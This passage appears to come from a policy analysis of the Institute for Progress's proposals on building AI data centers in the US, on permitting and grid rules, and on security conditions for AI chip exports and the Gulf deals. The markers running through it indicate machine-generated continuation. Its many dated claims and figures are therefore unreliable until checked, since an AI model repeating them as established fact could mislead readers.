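These measures would mostly protect the grid. A data center could adopt them all and still leave its model weights poorly protected, the danger that motivated the original bargain. The narrower demand makes sense for an energy regulator, whose job is to keep the grid reliable. But even if FERC had granted everything IFP asked for, IFP would have gotten only part of what it wanted from companies in 2025.

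### What Washington did

The federal government has adopted many of IFP's ideas for building data centers faster but few of its security conditions. President Biden's executive order of January 2025 opened federal land to AI data centers and set initial security requirements, which IFP thought were too weak. IFP also criticized the order for doing too little about permits and for requiring companies to use clean power, and it asked President Trump to replace the order.

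Trump did so in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318. The order offers federal land, financial support and faster environmental reviews to large data centers and to the gas, coal and nuclear plants that power them. It also revoked Biden's order, including its security requirements, and set no general security duties in their place, although IFP had asked for stricter ones.

Some developers were waiting up to seven years for a grid connection, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. In June 2026, FERC issued six orders giving grid operators 60 days to show that their rules met five criteria for fast connections and consumer protection. It wants operators to handle requests from the largest cloud companies within 90 days, and it requires data centers to pay for their own power and be flexible about how much they use, according to Claims Journal's *US Regulator Makes ‘Interventionist’ Pivot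 to Speed Data Centers* (2026). The flexibility and payment conditions are close to what IFP recommended, but they don't protect models from theft.

Congress took longer. By early February 2026, the lead Democratic negotiators, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, had paused permitting talks because the administration was blocking offshore wind projects. IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026) explained that the party out of power had little reason to support a deal if the president could still cancel the projects it cared about.

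In September, Heinrich, Whitehouse and two Republicans introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) called it "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet". The Senate passed it on November 19 by 62 votes to 33, and Congress had approved it by December 1, according to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (2026).

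The bill's best-known duties for data centers are financial. It directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need, as Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Heinrich's office cites an estimate that data centers could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich presented this as making data centers "pay their fair share". The bill thus offers companies faster construction in return for money, whereas IFP would offer it in return for better security.

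The bill may also work more slowly than its supporters hope. The Federation of American Scientists' *BAAJA Assumes a Government We Haven’t Built Yet (But Should)* (2026) argues that the government doesn't yet have the capacity the bill assumes.

### Objections at home

Environmentalists say the bill will help companies build gas-powered data centers, as Chow (2026) reports in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that a single gas plant for a Google data center in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide a year than San Francisco. IFP replies that gas has to provide much of the power at first, until geothermal plants and small reactors can take over. In 2025, it expected technology companies' promises to cut their emissions by 2030 to help bring about that change. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think those targets now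 look "shakier", which makes IFP's reply less convincing.

Data centers may also raise other people's electricity bills. A Dallas Fed working paper from March 2026, which IFP cites, found that they had increased wholesale prices in the main data center corridors. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University warns that household bills could rise significantly if data centers are connected to the grid faster without enough protection for households. IFP answers that many grid costs are fixed, so a large new customer can lower the average price if it pays the costs it causes. FERC and Congress have both taken steps toward requiring this. If regulators enforce the requirement, IFP may have a better answer to this objection than to any other.

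IFP's plan is weaker on local control. Its playbook favors sites where local governments have little say and suggests that Washington could override their zoning. It also proposes keeping some environmental reviews classified, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. IFP justifies these powers by citing urgent national security needs. But in June 2026 it warned that a public backlash could limit construction, and secret reviews seem likely to make a backlash worse.

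The opposition is already slowing projects. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. Local resistance to municipal permits has become a bottleneck, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (ABC News, 2026). Faster federal reviews probably won't help a company if a town council has rejected its project.

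The last objection is that AI companies don't need public money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose energy subsidies and tax cuts for such a profitable industry and want governments to concentrate on removing delays. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because IFP's financing proposals are mostly for new kinds of power plants, which private lenders consider too risky, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues would accept support for scarce grid equipment if the market had clearly failed. IFP's case is weaker where a very profitable company could finance the plant itself, as Amazon has begun to do.

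Data centers were a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Technology companies have since promised to accept fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets or pay more to the communities that host their data centers. Trump has urged communities to demand money from developers but not to turn them away.

On November 20, Trump also said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then added that they could if they paid "a tremendous tax". He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff, according to Rainey (2026) in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*.

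Taken literally, the threat would cover American companies' data centers in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, which Trump promoted in 2025. Like IFP's approach, a tax would aim to keep companies in the United States. IFP wants to do this by getting them electricity sooner, while a tax would make it more expensive to leave without adding any power at home.

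## What conditions does IFP want on AI chips and data centers abroad?

IFP supports selling American AI abroad, including advanced chips, provided the buyers accept conditions that make theft, smuggling and misuse harder. In 2024, Fist spoke of a "chips-for-peace" regime. The phrase recalls Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. An AI version would give countries access to chips in exchange for commitments about how they use them.

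The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave similar advice when the Trump administration was replacing the AI Diffusion Rule. It urged Washington to use chips as leverage in deals with countries that sit between the United States and China, and warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets.

### Better terms for safer chips

Export controls normally depend on how powerful a chip is and where it is going. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (May 2025), Tao Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, proposes that they also depend on how hard the chip is to smuggle or misuse. Manufacturers could then sell more abroad by making safer chips.

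Burga wanted to close a gap in the rules of early 2025. A company in a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license. The rules set no limit for the country as a whole, and a smuggler could set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 chips per company in less trusted countries. Companies there could still import up to 1,700 if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate from the Commerce Department.

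To earn the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that it can keep checking that the chip has not moved to a forbidden country, that the chip becomes much less useful for training large models if someone misuses it, or both. For example, the chip might need an operating license that the manufacturer can refuse to renew. Either feature would have to be expensive to remove.

The location check is the simpler of the two. A secure server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 930 miles away. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. A smuggler could take the chip offline, but the missing replies would alert the Commerce Department. Faking locations on a large scale would probably require extracting a secret key from every chip. Burga thinks only a hostile state could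 manage that, and so would not relax the controls on China or Russia even for certified chips.

Burga's list of less trusted countries included both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because it covered every country that the United States restricted over missile technology. But the proposal would have made little difference to the Gulf deals, because it applied to small sales that needed no license, while G42 and HUMAIN wanted tens of thousands of chips. The Commerce Department also withdrew the tier system that month. IFP applied the same principle to large deployments the following year.

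### American clouds instead of chip sales

In July 2025, President Trump created the AI Exports Program to sell "full-stack" packages of American chips, models and applications, with public financing, faster licensing and diplomacy. His order left open whether exporting compute meant selling the chips or renting them out. In *America's AI Exports Program*, IFP asks the government to include US-operated cloud services, and ideally to favor them in countries that are not close allies.

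The security argument is that an American operator keeps control of the chips. It can check who its customers are, keep basic records of how much compute they use, and cut off their access. A company that sells the chips outright gives up "both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders".

IFP also thinks selling cloud services is better business than selling only hardware. A cloud company can often serve a new country from an existing data center and build locally once there is enough demand. It earns money every month, and a Chinese competitor has to match its software as well as its chips. If an American company sells only the hardware, a Chinese company can supply everything that runs on it.

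The weak point is remote access, as IFP acknowledges in a footnote. A Chinese company that can rent a chip over the internet doesn't need to smuggle one. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and in April 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Neither was in force when IFP published its paper in March 2026, so no such rule required American operators to check their customers.

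This kind of renting is already common. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. These arrangements are legal under US law, so cloud services would keep compute from China only if Washington required customer checks and providers in other countries applied them too. The Tencent deal is not evidence that American operators are careless, because the provider was Japanese.

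The commercial argument has a similar gap. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A customer can stay with an American cloud for years while running a Chinese model on it. IFP may be right that such customers are unlikely to leave, but its wider aim is for them to use American models as well.

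AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* suggests renting chips in US data centers to foreigners. That would fit IFP's domestic campaign better than anything in the Gulf. But it would not satisfy governments that want their data kept in their own countries, and IFP thinks many do.

### What foreign buyers would get

IFP says most governments want American technology without depending on America, and a cloud that an American company can switch off looks like dependence. IFP's first answer is to build the data center in the buyer's country. By mid-2025, only 33 countries had any public cloud with AI chips. IFP expects a local site to satisfy the main demands of most other countries, because their data would stay in the country and their own courts and regulators would have a say.

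Its second answer is confidential computing. Companies routinely encrypt data when storing or sending it, but a normal chip has to decrypt the data to work on it, and the operator could then read it. Confidential computing uses protections built into the chip to shield the data during processing too. A health ministry could then use an American company's servers without showing the company its patients' records. The company would still decide how much capacity the ministry gets and could monitor its overall use. Many American cloud providers already offer confidential computing.

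The same technology can protect the American side. IFP suggests giving buyers a "sovereign evaluations toolkit" that would let them test an American model on their own premises without access to its weights.

Confidential computing stops the operator from seeing what a customer is computing, so the operator is less likely to notice a customer training a forbidden model and has to rely more on checking who the customer is. It also doesn't help a government that mainly fears losing access, since IFP prefers clouds partly because access can be revoked. IFP accepts that some buyers would rather own the hardware. It would encourage them to use the cloud by offering better financing, and it does not propose a ban on sales.

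### Safeguards for large deployments

IFP wants the Commerce Department to set minimum security measures for exports that give foreign countries direct access to a lot of advanced compute. IFP would base them on the Data Center Validated End User program, under which the department vets a data center's operator and then lets it receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In exchange, the operator verifies its customers, documents how they use the chips and reports on its compliance.

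An appendix lists what IFP would ask of the companies behind an export package:

- a security plan for staff, networks and buildings
- a guarantee that nobody will use the chips for military, surveillance or other purposes contrary to US security interests
- a ban on moving the hardware from the approved site
- prompt notice to the government if the chips change owner or go missing
- records of what arrived, when, and where it is now
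- access for American inspectors and auditors

For riskier destinations, IFP suggests stricter federal security standards and Burga's location checks, which Nvidia has since built into its Blackwell chips. The US government could also require the host country to act against smugglers. Small exports would stay almost free of restrictions.

IFP says these measures would also help exporters by making it less likely that a sudden rule change would stop a project halfway. The worry is reasonable, because the rules have changed quickly before. According to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. It began issuing licenses in August, after Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue.

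The program opened on March 16, 2026, two weeks after IFP's paper came out. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department had considered a separate licensing rule based on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, but withdrew it before formally issuing it. That rule might have given IFP's distinction between small and large exports some legal force.

### How the Gulf arrangements compare

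IFP wrote these conditions for the export program, and the Gulf deals were negotiated outside it. IFP doubts that Washington could repeat those deals widely, and it advises spending the program's money outside the Gulf because there is so little of it. The two main lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, have about $305 billion for the next six years, and they also have to finance roads, mines and power plants around the world. By comparison, the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

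IFP would give priority to "swing states" with more than 50 million people, an economy above $150 billion and a strong Chinese presence in technology, such as Indonesia and Brazil. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have too few people to qualify, regardless of the deals. The choice of markets still carries risk, since IFP names Indonesia in the same paper as a known transit point for smuggled chips. It argues that sticking to safer countries like Uruguay would leave the major economies to China.

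The paper also cites a G42 project in its warning about oversized projects. In May 2024, G42 and Microsoft announced a 1 GW data center in Kenya with both governments' backing. By September 2025, construction had reportedly not begun, partly because there were too few customers. IFP would rather projects start small and expand as demand grows.

The table compares the main conditions with what is public about the two Gulf deals.

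| What IFP wants | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| American companies operate the compute | mostly, if G42 gets only the reported fifth of the chips | less so, because HUMAIN owns its chips |
| Checks on who uses it | the two governments approve the cloud providers | no public details |
| Security plans and reporting | "rigorous" requirements for the 35,000 chips authorised in 2025, with no details | the same |
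| Government control over new chips | no license needed since July 2026 for the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 | license still needed |

The Emirati plan comes closer to IFP's model in the first two rows, but the July 2026 rule moves it further away in the last. Under the new rule, the UAE government and approved companies can receive advanced chips without a license. IFP has no objection in principle to approving a recipient once instead of reviewing every shipment, since the Validated End User program works the same way. But the rule also lets G42 take the chips itself, and IFP would prefer an American company to hold them, especially in a country that is not a close ally. The UAE made concessions in return under the wider deal, including a promise to cut AI ties with China.

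Critics who think Washington has been too generous to the UAE often point to MGX, an Emirati investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs G42. In 2025, MGX invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. Democratic senators called this a conflict of interest because the president's family stood to profit while his government was deciding how many chips the UAE could have. The White House has denied any connection. IFP's conditions would not address this problem because they apply to the companies and the buyers, not to the officials who approve the sales.

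Outsiders also can't tell whether the "rigorous" requirements of November 2025 resemble IFP's list. The GB300s that G42 and HUMAIN are buying are Blackwell chips, so location checks should be technically possible. But it is not public whether the US government demanded those checks or the right to inspect the sites.

### Do chips sold abroad reduce American supply?

Whether Gulf data centers take chips away from American ones depends largely on whether chips or power are scarcer, a question IFP's playbook left open. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) is much firmer on chip scarcity, but it covers sales to China, not the Gulf.

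An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory and advanced packaging to join the two, and a shortage of any one of them limits production. In early 2026, all three were in short supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer production was three times its capacity. The three main memory suppliers had sold out for 2026, and TSMC's packaging lines were overbooked until at least mid-2026.

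IFP uses the memory shortage to estimate how much compute the United States loses when Nvidia makes its older H200 chip for China. Each H200 needs six stacks of memory and each newer B200 needs eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. But a B200 has nearly 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that suppliers can't make any more memory.

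IFP is more cautious about chips already in stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and there was little sign that American customers wanted them at the going price.

The Gulf case differs in two ways. G42 and HUMAIN are buying current chips, so each one they buy would mean roughly one fewer similar chip for the United States. The quantities are also modest so far. IFP estimates that American companies produced around 11 million AI chips in 2025. The 70,000 chips authorised for G42 and HUMAIN are 0.6% of that, and the UAE's reported 500,000 a year would be about 4.5%. Their share of total computing power would be higher, since they are among the best chips. At 500,000 a year, the effect on American buyers would be noticeable but far too small to decide who leads in AI.

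Whether an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi count as a loss to American supply depends on whom they serve. Under a January 2026 rule, sellers of H200s to China must certify that American supply is sufficient and that the sale won't take factory capacity from American users, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The rule covers only supply for use in the United States. IFP notes that this leaves out chips that American companies install abroad, unless those chips serve American users remotely. Sales to the Gulf face no such test. If they did, most of Stargate UAE would probably count as a loss, because its main purpose is to serve customers in the region.

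IFP has not proposed such a test for friendly countries. In its October 2025 report on selling Blackwell chips to China, IFP warned that a shortage would leave fewer chips for "the United States and the rest of the world", so other foreign buyers would lose out along with American ones. Its October 2026 paper, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, also compares the United States with China, and argues that the government could use powers it already has to double the American lead by the end of 2027. Chips in Abu Dhabi don't reduce that lead as long as Chinese companies can't use them, so for IFP the conditions on access matter more than the number of chips.

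Even so, exports and domestic data centers compete for the same chips while the shortage lasts. IFP's preference for clouds eases the conflict somewhat, since an American operator could in principle give American customers priority on chips abroad, but it can't do that with chips that HUMAIN owns. New memory factories are not due to start mass production until at least 2027, by which time Stargate UAE is supposed to be receiving most of its chips.
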